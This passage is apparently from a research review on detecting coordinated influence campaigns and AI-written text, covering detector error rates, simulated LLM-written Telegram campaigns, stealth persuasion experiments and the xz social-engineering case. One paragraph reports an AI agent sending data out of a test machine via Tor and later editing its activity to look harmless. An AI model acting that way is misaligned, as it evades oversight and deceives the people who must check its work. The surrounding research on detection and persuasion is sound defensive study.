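One study tested three detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, with AI text from two small language models. The best was Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two models. The study first applied a single threshold to all lengths, chosen to give 5 percent false positives on 200-token texts, and then set a separate threshold for each length to give the same false positive rate.

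| Length in tokens | Human texts wrongly flagged, single threshold | AI texts caught, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% |

Separate thresholds keep the false-positive rate near 5 percent, but the detector then misses most short AI texts. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 comments, each 50 tokens long, the detector would correctly flag about 22 of them and wrongly flag about 45 human comments. Janga and Zhan propose that a detector should not classify texts at lengths where it catches too few AI texts. When they required detectors to catch at least half of the AI texts, only Binoculars at 200 tokens qualified.

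Detectors trained on examples can do better. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested one on Kazakh texts cut to 50 words. At its default threshold, it wrongly flagged 26.9 percent of the human texts. A threshold fitted to texts of that length reduced this to 1.5 percent while still catching 79.4 percent of the AI texts. But detection fell sharply for models absent from the detector's training data.

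Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, trained detectors on AI messages that imitated real Reddit and Telegram users. One detector had an AUC of 0.96 on single messages of this kind, but only 0.72 on single posts by real AI-powered Twitter accounts. Averaging its scores over all of an account's posts raised the AUC to 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. These accounts were probably easy to detect, because researchers had found them through posts that revealed they were bots. Averaging also doesn't help when an account sends only one letter.

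Suppose a regulator has a perfect test for AI-written text and receives 200 letters, 20 of them from a campaign run entirely by AI. If 30 percent of the other 180 writers had used an AI assistant, the test would correctly flag 74 letters, only 20 of them from the campaign. Discarding all 74 would mean discarding letters from 54 honest people.

### Joining content to network features

Similar content is stronger evidence when the same accounts also post close together in time and have similar positions in a network. Ng and Iamnitchi (2023), in *Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media*, combine these signals in five stages:

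1. They link accounts that use the same hashtags. For each hashtag they take the smaller of the two accounts' counts, then add these up. If one account used two hashtags 5 and 3 times and another used them 2 and 4 times, their link has a weight of 2 + 3 = 5. They drop links with a weight of 1.
2. They remove links that a null model can explain by the accounts' general tendency to share hashtags with others.
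3. They use the Louvain algorithm to divide the remaining network into clusters, which tend to correspond to topics.
4. For each link they record its weight, how similar in meaning the two accounts' posts under shared hashtags are, the typical time between those posts, and how similar the accounts' positions in the network are.
5. An isolation forest looks for unusual links in each cluster. This program repeatedly splits the data at random, and unusual links take fewer splits to separate from the rest. Ng and Iamnitchi then discard any whose time gap is longer than the median for ordinary links in the cluster.

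The method was applied to 3,594 Twitter accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency and to the same number of accounts that had tweeted about data science. The table gives median values for four of the 11 clusters, listing unusual links before ordinary ones.

| Cluster | Similarity in meaning | Similarity in network position | Time between posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian agency, world news | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.45 / 0.26 | 9 minutes / 26 minutes |
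| Russian agency, Ukraine conflict | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.27 | 1 minute / 5 minutes |
| Russian agency, US election | 0.59 / 0.46 | 0.62 / 0.26 | 20 minutes / 6 days |
| Data science | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 0.33 | 5 hours / 3 days |

Comparing content alone would have missed the world-news cluster, whose posts were less alike than those about data science. Its 13 accounts with unusual links stood out because they used the same hashtags thousands of times, typically within minutes of one another. In the Ukraine cluster, accounts joined by unusual links posted content as similar in meaning as accounts joined by ordinary links did, but the two kinds of link had very different positions in the network.

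The study doesn't show how well the method separates campaign accounts from organic ones. Every account in the Russian data belonged to the campaign, so the "ordinary" links there connected campaign accounts too. The isolation forest also found unusual links in the data-science discussion, and their network positions were as similar as those in the Ukraine cluster. Ng and Iamnitchi judged the discussion to be organic based on its content and long time gaps. They acknowledge that someone still has to examine the posts before calling a cluster inauthentic.

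## The signals compared on campaigns written by AI

Studies of exposed campaigns rarely establish which of the other accounts were innocent, and people wrote most of the messages in those campaigns. In October 2026 Antonakaki and Ioannidis published *TeleTwin*, which avoids both problems. They had a language model write campaigns, placed these among real Telegram messages and ran five detectors on the mixture. Because they had created the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels were part of the campaigns.

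### Fictional campaigns in real traffic

The real messages were 1.07 million posts from 195 public Telegram channels, dated between March and August 2025. About a fifth concerned the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found most of the channels by following forwarded messages from six starting points, then searched for political perspectives they had missed. They collected only English and Russian text, and the large Israeli outlets post in Hebrew, so Israeli channels supplied only 5 percent of the conflict messages.

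Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. The model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel as cover, in the style of a real channel. In most campaigns, each channel also posted the campaign's message four times a day. Some messages were accusations that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys, and others were vague rumours, for example that a new humanitarian corridor would open. The researchers added the posts only to their own copy of the data, so nothing appeared on Telegram.

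They built 20 versions, which differed in several ways:

- **Wording:** the channels copied one text, paraphrased it, divided it between English and Russian, or restated it in their borrowed voices.
- **Timing:** they posted within five minutes of a set time or over six hours.
- **Links:** the posts either carried the same link or had none.
- **Period:** the campaign ran in a calm fortnight in July 2025 or in the first two weeks of the June war between Iran and Israel.
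- **Frequency:** each channel posted the message four times a day or once.

The detectors looked for identical text, shared links, synchronised posting, similar wording and similar meaning. The table gives the AUC of each on a selection of the campaigns, averaged over three separately written copies. The campaigns all had ten channels, no links and four campaign posts a day unless otherwise noted in the table. For a campaign with n channels, the last column gives the share of the n channels ranked highest by the similar-meaning detector that belong to the campaign.

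| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Similar wording | Similar meaning | Campaign share of top list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Copied, over six hours | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Paraphrased, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Paraphrased, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 100% |
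| The same, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% |
| The same, five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 100% |
| The same, during the war | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 100% |
| English and Russian, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Vague rumour, paraphrased | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Vague rumour, paraphrased, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 10% |
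| Vague rumour, borrowed voices, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 3% |

Matching identical text worked perfectly on copied posts, but its AUC was between 0.36 and 0.53 on all the reworded campaigns. The AUC often fell below 0.5, probably because some real channels publish identical text and the reworded campaigns hardly ever did. Synchrony had an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97 when the channels posted together and 0.42 to 0.54 when they spread their posts over six hours. Shared links were a perfect signal when the posts had them and no signal otherwise.

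Similar wording worked better, but it was less effective for small campaigns, during the war, and for rumours without a distinctive name. Similar meaning gave an AUC of 1.00 for every campaign with four posts a day, including those that mixed English and Russian.

The invented relief group made the test easier than real detection, because no real channel mentioned it. Most real campaigns promote a claim that honest people also make. The vague rumours are a fairer test, and the detector that looks for similar meaning still found them at four posts a day. Real organisers may also use channels with years of history, whereas the test channels were two weeks old.

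### How a high AUC can go with a useless list

Posting once a day instead of four times left far fewer campaign channels among the ten most suspicious. The number fell from ten to one for the paraphrased rumour, and from nine to an average of 0.3 for the rumour in borrowed voices, or one campaign channel across three lists of ten. Picking ten of the 205 channels at random would have found 0.5 campaign channels on average. But the AUC was still 0.94 for the first campaign and 0.87 for the second.

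Suppose a ranking puts 12 of 195 organic channels first, then the ten campaign channels, then the other 183 organic channels. Of the 1,950 possible pairs of a campaign channel and an organic one, only 10 × 12 = 120 are in the wrong order. The AUC is therefore 0.94, although the top ten contains no campaign channels. AUC gives every pair equal weight, including the many pairs with channels near the bottom that no analyst would look at.

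In this example, an analyst could still find the whole campaign by reviewing 22 channels. But with 19,500 organic channels and the same AUC, about 1,200 of them would rank above a typical campaign channel.

The way the detector calculates its scores explains why frequency mattered so much. For two channels that post equally often, the strength of their link is the number of matches divided by the number of posts each made. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest links. A channel with ten cover posts and four campaign posts a day can have four matches among 14 posts with each partner, so its score is about

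5 × 4/14 ≈ 1.43

With one campaign post a day, the score is

5 × 1/11 ≈ 0.45

This assumes that every campaign post matches its counterparts and that cover posts never match. In a calm week with no campaign, a tenth of the real channels scored above 0.44. The quieter campaign channels therefore scored about as high as the most repetitive real ones, so no threshold could have separated the two groups cleanly.

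### Who gets flagged by mistake

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also set each detector's threshold low enough to find 80 percent of the campaign channels and counted how many real channels it flagged. For campaigns with four posts a day, the detector for similar meaning flagged at most 0.3 percent of real channels. For the rumour in borrowed voices, posted once a day, it flagged 16.6 percent. It therefore flagged about 32 real channels along with eight from the campaign, a precision of roughly 20 percent.

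The errors fell mainly on certain political communities. The table compares the results for that campaign with those for similar wording during the war. *TeleTwin* gives wartime figures for only some of the groups.

| Community | Wrongly flagged for similar meaning, quiet campaign | Wrongly flagged for similar wording, during the war |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% | – |
| Aggregators of public footage and reports | 29% | 56% |
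| Aligned with Iran | 27% | – |
| Pro-Russian | 16% | – |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% | 8% |
| Israeli | 0% | 62.5% |

The Israeli channels went from the least flagged group to the most flagged, so a detector that appears fair to a community in one test may not be fair to it in another. But there were only eight Israeli channels, and the 62.5 percent that were flagged amount to five. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the pattern to channels that relay the same news agencies or official sources. They also could not confirm that the real channels were independent. Some of the state-aligned outlets may have been coordinating, in which case flagging them was correct.

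### A background written by AI

A second experiment also simulated the surrounding channels. The model that had written the campaigns wrote the posts for 100 channels, each based on the past posts of a real one, while 20 state-affiliated channels replayed their real messages. All five detectors failed. The detector for similar meaning had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.58 in two runs on a paraphrased campaign, a kind it had found perfectly in real traffic. Finding 80 percent of the campaign channels meant flagging more than half of the 120 others.

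The simulated channels were too much alike. With no campaign present, the median channel's score for similar meaning was 0.14 in the real data and 6.1 in the simulation, about 40 times higher. All the simulated channels reacted to the same news in the style of one model. They also wrote about the conflict more often, in 55 percent of their messages in a test on June 2025, compared with 38 percent for the real channels. The campaign posts were also harder to spot because the channels carrying them published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis consider this the smaller cause.

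A real platform full of AI-written posts would probably be more varied than the simulation, since its users would have different models and different instructions. Still, *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found at least one simple signal of coordination for 13.7 percent of the 27,270 agents it examined on Moltbook. The signals were duplicate posts, closely matching hours of activity, numbered variants of one name, and agents replying to themselves. In the largest case, 136 agents made 2,411 posts of the same command to create a digital token. A command has to follow a fixed format, so the identical text does not prove that one person ran all 136. The study did not compare the meanings of posts, and nobody has measured whether Moltbook is as uniform as the simulation.

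When the researchers let simulated organic channels see campaign posts, 10 to 15 of them restated the campaign's message in their own posts, between 24 and 50 times per run. None did so when the campaign posts were hidden. The detector flagged many of these organic channels as members of the campaign. In each of the two runs with a paraphrased message, it flagged 11 of the 15.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that the channels a campaign has influenced are among those most likely to be mistaken for its members. The evidence for this is thin, because the detector also flagged about half of the other organic channels in those runs. The "persuaded" channels were also language models, which may repeat a claim from their feed more readily than a human editor would. But any detector based on content could plausibly have this problem, since people who adopt a campaign's message will sound like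 the campaign.

### Whether going quiet costs influence

Detectors may not need to find quiet campaigns, because a campaign that says little may persuade few people. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) supports this with a field experiment that gave 3,160 people a custom-built chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the case moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

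Participants also noticed open persuasion much more easily than stealthy persuasion. They rated the openly arguing chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher for "trying to persuade" them than people who had an unrelated chat rated theirs. The stealthy chatbot's rating was 0.13 standard deviations higher than an unmodified chatbot's.

The stealthy chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the subject. Infrequency explains only part of the result, because Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who did receive the message moved by 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations but were no more persuaded. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open argument. The experiment is therefore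 better evidence that brief, restrained arguments are weak than that rare ones are. It also tested one chatbot that people knew was an AI, not a set of accounts posing as strangers.

Coordinated accounts can be active enough for a detector to find and still persuade hardly anyone to pass their messages on. *Post-hoc evaluation of nodes influence in information cascades* (2024) studied about 4,000 chains of reposts on Twitter around the 2019 UK election. The coordinated accounts it identified had far less influence than the same number of accounts could have had in the best positions. In synthetic data, a few well-placed accounts were enough for the maximum effect. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* also found that coordinated accounts had a negligible effect on users outside their group.

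A study of product ratings shows more directly that influence and detectability can come apart. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, took old Amazon reviews and changed six ratings in selected blocks of 30 to five stars. Their detector first measures how far each block departs from the product's usual ratings. Only then does it check which accounts keep appearing in distorted blocks. The researchers attributed the same false ratings to different numbers of invented accounts:

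| Times each account was used | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.500 | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.706 | 0.797 |

The false ratings distorted the products' scores equally in every case, but the chance of tracing them to particular accounts varied. For accounts used only once, tracing was no better than guessing. Guo and colleagues state that their method does not handle one-off attacks or disposable identities.

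Even reused accounts were hard to find in practice. The researchers hid accounts with eight false ratings each among about 1.68 million real ones. An investigator following the detector's ranking would have had to inspect 5,144 accounts on average to find half of the hidden ones. Ranking accounts by their number of reviews in the data would have required inspecting 907, because few real accounts had as many as eight.

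A persuader who says less to each person to avoid detection therefore loses influence. The loss is much smaller when many accounts contribute to one total, such as an average rating or a count of letters, because each account then needs to do very little.

### One target and six messages

These limits on quiet campaigns apply mainly to large audiences. Even the quietest campaigns in *TeleTwin* contained 140 posts in two weeks. The pressure on the maintainer of xz, a data compression library included in many Linux systems, consisted of about six emails.

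According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens sent the maintainer of xz seven emails between 22 April and 22 June 2022. Six complained about slow progress or urged him to hand over control, and one asked whether part of the project was still maintained. On 29 June he replied that Jia Tan, a helpful newcomer, was "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of the year, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on affected machines. The timeline concludes that the complainers were probably invented to help Jia Tan gain control, and nothing in it suggests that AI was involved.

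The six emails added pressure, but Jia Tan's useful work since October 2021 had already made a case for a bigger role. The maintainer first mentioned such a role on 19 May, when only one complaint and the question had arrived.

A single AI may be able to persuade someone without help from other agents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a policy with an AI or a human in conversations with a median of six exchanges. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI moved their agreement by about 13 percentage points more, and elite debaters by about 8. Among people contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such fading is a serious problem for a campaign that wants to change public opinion before a distant election, but much less of one if the target signs a permit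 the same afternoon.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words, far longer than the xz emails. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it was about as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. The participants were paid volunteers rating policies, and officials with a duty to check evidence may be harder to persuade. But when one persuader uses one name, there is no coordination to detect. Adding two more accounts, as in the experiment by Song and colleagues, creates some dependence between accounts but far too few messages for the detectors in *TeleTwin*.

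The argument that quietness protects people is therefore weak for a single decision-maker. The remaining evidence is mostly about identities. Brian Krebs, a security journalist, observed that many of the email addresses in the xz case had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. In the net-neutrality comments, the suspicious names did appear in leaked data. A missing history is only weak evidence, because an honest person who values privacy may also write from a new address.

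Overlapping account details are stronger evidence. A message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024) quotes an alert from the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects. The foundation had received similar emails under different names, with overlapping addresses associated with GitHub. The sender or senders demanded an urgent update to a project to fix "critical vulnerabilities", without naming any, and wanted control of the project. Both the similar content and the overlapping addresses suggested that the emails were connected, although there were only a few of them.

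Names can also reappear at revealing moments. Someone called Hans Jansen contributed code to xz in June 2023 that the backdoor later relied on. In March 2024 he asked Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the compromised release. More previously unknown addresses, in the same format of a name followed by digits, then supported the request. Each reappearance adds a little of the history that statistical detectors need, but this one came nine months after the code contribution.

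Technical traces can be decisive, but the target seldom has access to them. AISI discovered the July 2026 incident because its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The myNetwork maintainer could see only the public discussion, and after someone challenged the code change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

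## Where false positives come from

Lowering a detector's threshold to catch quieter campaigns also flags more people who belong to no campaign, and such people are usually the large majority. Suppose 10,000 people comment on a proposed rule, 100 of them belong to a campaign, and a detector finds 80 of the 100. If it also flags 1 percent of the other 9,900 commenters, it adds 99 false positives, so only 45 percent of its flags are right. If it flags 16.6 percent of them, the rate *TeleTwin* recorded for its quietest campaign, it adds about 1,643 false positives, and fewer than 5 percent of its flags are right.

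The general formula is

precision = *rb* / [*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

where *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. The table keeps recall at 80 percent.

| False-positive rate | Precision if 100 of 10,000 belong to the campaign | Precision if 10 of 10,000 do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89% | 44% |
| 1% | 45% | 7% |
| 16.6% | 5% | 0.5% |

The same arithmetic applies to headline figures on fake accounts, which mean little without the detection method's error rates. According to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026), a company that studied Georgia's race for governor attributed as many as 1 in 4 replies on X to inauthentic accounts in periods such as debate week. If its method caught 80 percent of inauthentic replies and wrongly flagged 1 percent of genuine ones, the true share would be about 30 percent. If it wrongly flagged 16.6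 percent, the true share would be about 13 percent and most of the flags would be wrong.

Comparing pairs of accounts also produces false positives, because there are so many pairs. Ten thousand commenters form about 50 million. The null model by Silva and colleagues uses 100,000 simulated draws, so it cannot give a pair a *p*-value below about 1 in 100,000. If an investigator linked every pair that reached this minimum, about 500 pairs would qualify by chance. Each commenter belongs to 9,999 pairs, so each would have nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one false link. A Bonferroni correction at the usual 5 percent level would require a *p*-value below about 1 in 1 billion, and the simulation would need about 1 billion draws to measure one that small.

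It is easier to ignore isolated pairs and look for groups. At the same threshold, the expected number of trios in which all three people are linked by chance is only about 0.0002. But this only protects people from being flagged because of coincidence, since honest people who behave alike for a reason also form groups.

### Reacting to the same news

News causes the most false positives in timing signals, because the number of message pairs that coincide by chance grows with the square of the number of messages. The real Telegram channels in *TeleTwin* posted 10,201 messages about the region's conflicts on 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, compared with a median of 1,003 a day that summer. If each day's messages had been spread evenly, about 700 pairs would have shared a two-minute interval on the median day and about 72,000 on 13 June.

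Ordinary sharing can also be fast, and one forwarded message in ten appeared within about two minutes of the original. News also makes wording more similar, since people repeat the same names and official statements. This probably contributed to the wartime errors in *TeleTwin*, where the detector for similar wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Memes and viral trends can have the same effect. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) attributes such alignment mostly to shared emotion or identity, not to strategy.

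The best control is a comparison group exposed to the same event. If the suspected accounts discussed a war, an investigator can compare them with other accounts that discussed it on the same day, or shuffle the records only within each hour so that the null model keeps the surge in activity. The same controls apply to investors who all sell after a company reports bad results.

This control has two weaknesses. A campaign that waits for a big story and posts along with everyone else will look normal for that day. And a rare event, such as the outbreak of a war, has no earlier equivalent to show how much similarity to expect.

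### Organising in the open

Unions, churches, fan clubs and trade associations often give their members a letter to sign. These letters look like a covert campaign because they have matching text, arrive in a rush before the deadline and sometimes come through the same sending service. Officials who treat these signs as proof that the letters are fake can dismiss thousands of real people.

In February 2019 Sven Schulze, a German member of the European Parliament, noticed that the messages he was receiving against Article 13 all came from Gmail accounts. Article 13 was a proposed EU copyright rule that critics said would force platforms to filter uploads. Schulze took the Gmail addresses as a sign that the messages were fake, according to Techdirt's *German Politician Thinks Gmail Constituent Messages Are All Faked By Google* (2019).

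Whether the shared provider was suspicious depends on how common Gmail was among the people likely to write. Suppose Schulze had counted 20 emails. If 30 percent of likely writers used Gmail, 20 independent emails would all come from Gmail about once in 29 billion times. If 90 percent did, it would happen 12 percent of the time. The higher figure may be closer to the truth. Germans organised much of their opposition on YouTube, as Chevret-Castellani (2021) describes in *#Savetheinternet-Wir sind keine Bots*, and YouTube users sign in with Google accounts, so the general population was probably the wrong comparison group.

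The opponents responded by protesting in person. About 5,000 people marched in Berlin on 2 March, ten times as many as the organisers had expected, some with signs reading "We are not bots", according to Global Voices' *We are not bots* (2019). Later that month there were 40 rallies in Germany alone. DW reported that police counted 40,000 people in Munich and 10,000 in Berlin, where the organisers counted 30,000. EDRi, a digital rights network that opposed the rule, said people also took their concerns directly to their representatives.

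The marches proved that many real people held the view, but not that a separate person had sent each email. *Did Google Astroturf Group Fail to Report Copyright Lobbying to Canadian Authorities?*, a post on The Trichordist, a blog hostile to the protesters, accuses an advocacy group of flooding the parliament with pre-formatted messages, automated calls and fake emails. CopyBuzz, which sided with the protesters, argues that websites for sending pre-formatted emails are often the only practical way for ordinary citizens to be heard. Both accounts could be partly true.

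Finding the original template helps to separate open mobilisation from a covert campaign. If a union has published the letter and asked its members to send it, the matching text has an innocent explanation, and officials can treat the letters as one argument with many signatures. But a published template doesn't prove that the people named agreed to sign. In the 2017 net-neutrality consultation, some campaigns submitted form letters from real supporters, while others submitted them under stolen names.

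Researchers can make a similar mistake when they use a rule to label their data. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* examined the 2019 UK election and classed accounts as coordinated if they were joined by links in the top 1 percent for similarity. The data included hashtags such as #VoteLabour and #VoteConservative, so keen party supporters who spent a month reposting the same politicians could qualify. Di Marco and colleagues reused these labels and warn that the labels show only coordinated behaviour, because the data don't reveal whether the accounts were authentic. The original study notes that researchers have had only limited success in telling authentic from inauthentic coordination.

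Some cases remain ambiguous even after a closer look. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* found a group of accounts that posted in sync and appealed for donations to families in Gaza. The accounts reused profile pictures, and most of their usernames ended in "family". The study describes them as probably inauthentic. A fraudster could have created them, but so could a volunteer helping several real families.

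### Seeing bots without a detector

Schulze used no software, and people's impressions also produce false positives. *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"), an October 2026 article from the Ukrainian outlet Texty, describes research from Indiana University. It reports that people overestimate how common social bots are and tend to take their opponents for bots.

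The same month, after Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex, many social media users, and President Volodymyr Zelensky, felt that hostile replies had become rarer. A chart showing that automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen almost to zero seemed to confirm the rumour that the strikes had silenced Russian bots. But most of that traffic came from web crawlers, programs that index pages for search engines, as Facciani (2026) explains in *The Russian Bots Didn't Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?*. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, by the analysis company Graphika, compared the activity of accounts supporting the German party AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and Reform UK before and after the strikes. It found no notable decline, although the comparison could not establish that every account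 was genuine.

### Sharing interests and sources

People who follow the same subject read the same sources and share the same links, which can produce false positives in network signals. Suppose 10,000 equally popular links are circulating, 200 of them about one conflict, and two accounts each share 40 of those 200. A null model in which accounts choose from all 10,000 links predicts an overlap of 40 × 40 / 10,000 = 0.16 links. If they choose only from the links about the conflict, the predicted overlap is 40 × 40 / 200 = 8. An overlap of eight links is therefore extremely unlikely under the first calculation, even though shared interest in the conflict is enough to explain it. The null model by Silva and colleagues leaves out topic, so it resembles the first calculation.

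A mistake of this kind may explain why Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, concluded that campaigns run by 13 states had deliberately worked together. They compared the campaigns only with one another. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, repeated the comparison with control accounts that had discussed the same subjects at the same time.

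For reposts and replies, Pantè and colleagues gave each account a score for its interest in another country's campaign:

score = (*s* / *S*) × (*s* / *P*)

Here *s* is how often the account reposted or replied to that campaign, *S* is its total number of reposts or replies, and *P* is the number of original posts the campaign published. An account that directed 5 of its 50 reposts at a campaign with 100 posts would score 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The formula gives less weight to very active accounts and very large campaigns, since those will interact often anyway. The researchers also compared shared links, hashtags, reposts and wording. For each pair of countries, they then tested whether the campaign accounts scored higher than the controls.

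None of the 197 tests was significant. Campaigns from Qatar and from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had looked connected in the overall network, but their *p*-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies. The most suspicious pair, Armenia and Russia, had a *p*-value of 0.39, so the result did not depend on Pantè and colleagues' strict Bonferroni threshold.

The study leaves no evidence of coordination between states, but it does not prove that there was none. None of the 197 tests had a p-value below 0.05. If campaign and control accounts had behaved alike, about ten should have by chance, though the exact number is uncertain because the tests overlap. The control accounts may have had more contact across borders than the campaign accounts, which would make real coordination harder to detect.

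Good matches for campaign accounts are difficult to find. In the hashtag-matched collection by Seckin and colleagues, the controls for the median campaign covered only 31 percent of its hashtags and 44 percent of its dates. Campaign accounts that never used hashtags may have no proper match. Matching on popular hashtags also favours very active users, and when a detector correctly flags spammers among the controls, they appear to be false positives.

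Adding the topic to the null model can make a detector miss campaigns if the topic is too narrow. If a campaign invents a scandal about a factory and writes most of the posts on it, its behaviour will look normal under a null model built from those posts.

Investigators can find out which real people a detector harms by measuring its false-positive rate separately for each community. They do this with accounts known to be organic, grouped by language, political view or type of organisation. In the quiet campaign in *TeleTwin*, the overall false-positive rate was 16.6 percent, but the rates for individual communities ranged from zero to 30 percent.

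Small groups make such audits uncertain. The detector for similar meaning flagged none of the eight Israeli channels in that test, but its false-positive rate for such channels could still be as high as 37 percent (95 percent confidence interval). The five wrong flags out of eight in the wartime test are consistent with a rate anywhere from 24 to 91 percent. To establish that a rate is below 1 percent, an auditor needs roughly 300 organic accounts from that community and no errors among them. The auditor must also know that the accounts are organic, which is what the detector was meant to determine. If the platform relaxes the threshold for a badly affected community, organisers have a reason to place their accounts there.

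### Using the same AI assistant

People who ask the same assistant for help may submit letters with similar arguments and phrasing. There is little direct evidence on how often detectors flag such letters as coordinated, but researchers have measured how similar a model's answers to the same request are.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average semantic similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

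Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

Much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers that responded to one request with different ideas, for example by likening time to a river and to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, Jiang and colleagues found that 61 percent scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That share is two to three times as high, so the shared request does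 not explain all of the similarity. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* states that the random pairs only give a sense of scale and are not a matched baseline.

The narrower comparison is the relevant one for a regulator, because all the letters in a consultation answer the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when the requests differ, answers from the same model are barely more similar than answers from different models, with median similarities of 0.111 and 0.109.

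Suppose 60 of 200 honest residents each ask the same assistant for a letter opposing a factory and give it no details. Their letters form 1,770 pairs. If 61 percent of the pairs scored above 0.8, there would be about 1,080 matches. Even at 20 percent, the rate found for different ideas, there would be 354. A campaign of 20 letters can produce at most 190 matches among its own letters, so it would not stand out.

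Real residents would probably write more varied letters than this, since they would mention their own homes and children. In a test by Schaeffer and colleagues, rewording the request made the answers somewhat more varied. The most common idea made up 48 percent of the answers they could classify under the plain request, and 34 to 35 percent under the most effective rewordings. The 0.8 threshold also can't be applied directly to detectors that use other models to measure similarity.

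An investigator can build a baseline by having popular assistants write letters on the same subject from many different honest requests, then treat only similarity beyond that baseline as suspicious. But a campaign that uses the same assistants with equally varied requests will stay within the baseline. The investigator also has to guess which assistants people used, and companies update them often.

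Comparing the letters with ones that people wrote unaided would be more informative, but such letters are becoming hard to obtain. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three requests, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

### Running on the same model

Independent agents that run on the same model can share similar content as well as write alike. When *TeleTwin* simulated ordinary Telegram channels with a single model, the channels converged on the same items, even though each agent was based on a different real channel. At least four channels forwarded the same message in 3.2 percent of cases, compared with 1.1 percent in the real data. The most widely forwarded message reached 12 simulated channels, twice the real maximum. A detector that looks for shared reposts could therefore link these agents even if it ignored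 their wording. Agents with shared schedules can also post at matching times.

A fair test compares suspected agents with unrelated agents that run on the same model and read the same feed. This requires knowing which model each agent uses, which owners may not disclose. The test also fails if unrelated agents are already as similar to each other as campaign agents are. Using agents that run on different models may not add enough variety, because Jiang and colleagues measured similarity across models too.

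Even if agents agree because of a common cause and not because they coordinated, their agreement is not strong evidence that they are right. If two unrelated agents review a code change and both consider it safe, they may have overlooked the same flaw because they run on the same model.

### Believing or attracting a campaign

A successful campaign creates false positives when real people repeat its message. In *TeleTwin*'s simulation, organic channels repeated the campaign's story, and most of those that did followed a campaign channel.

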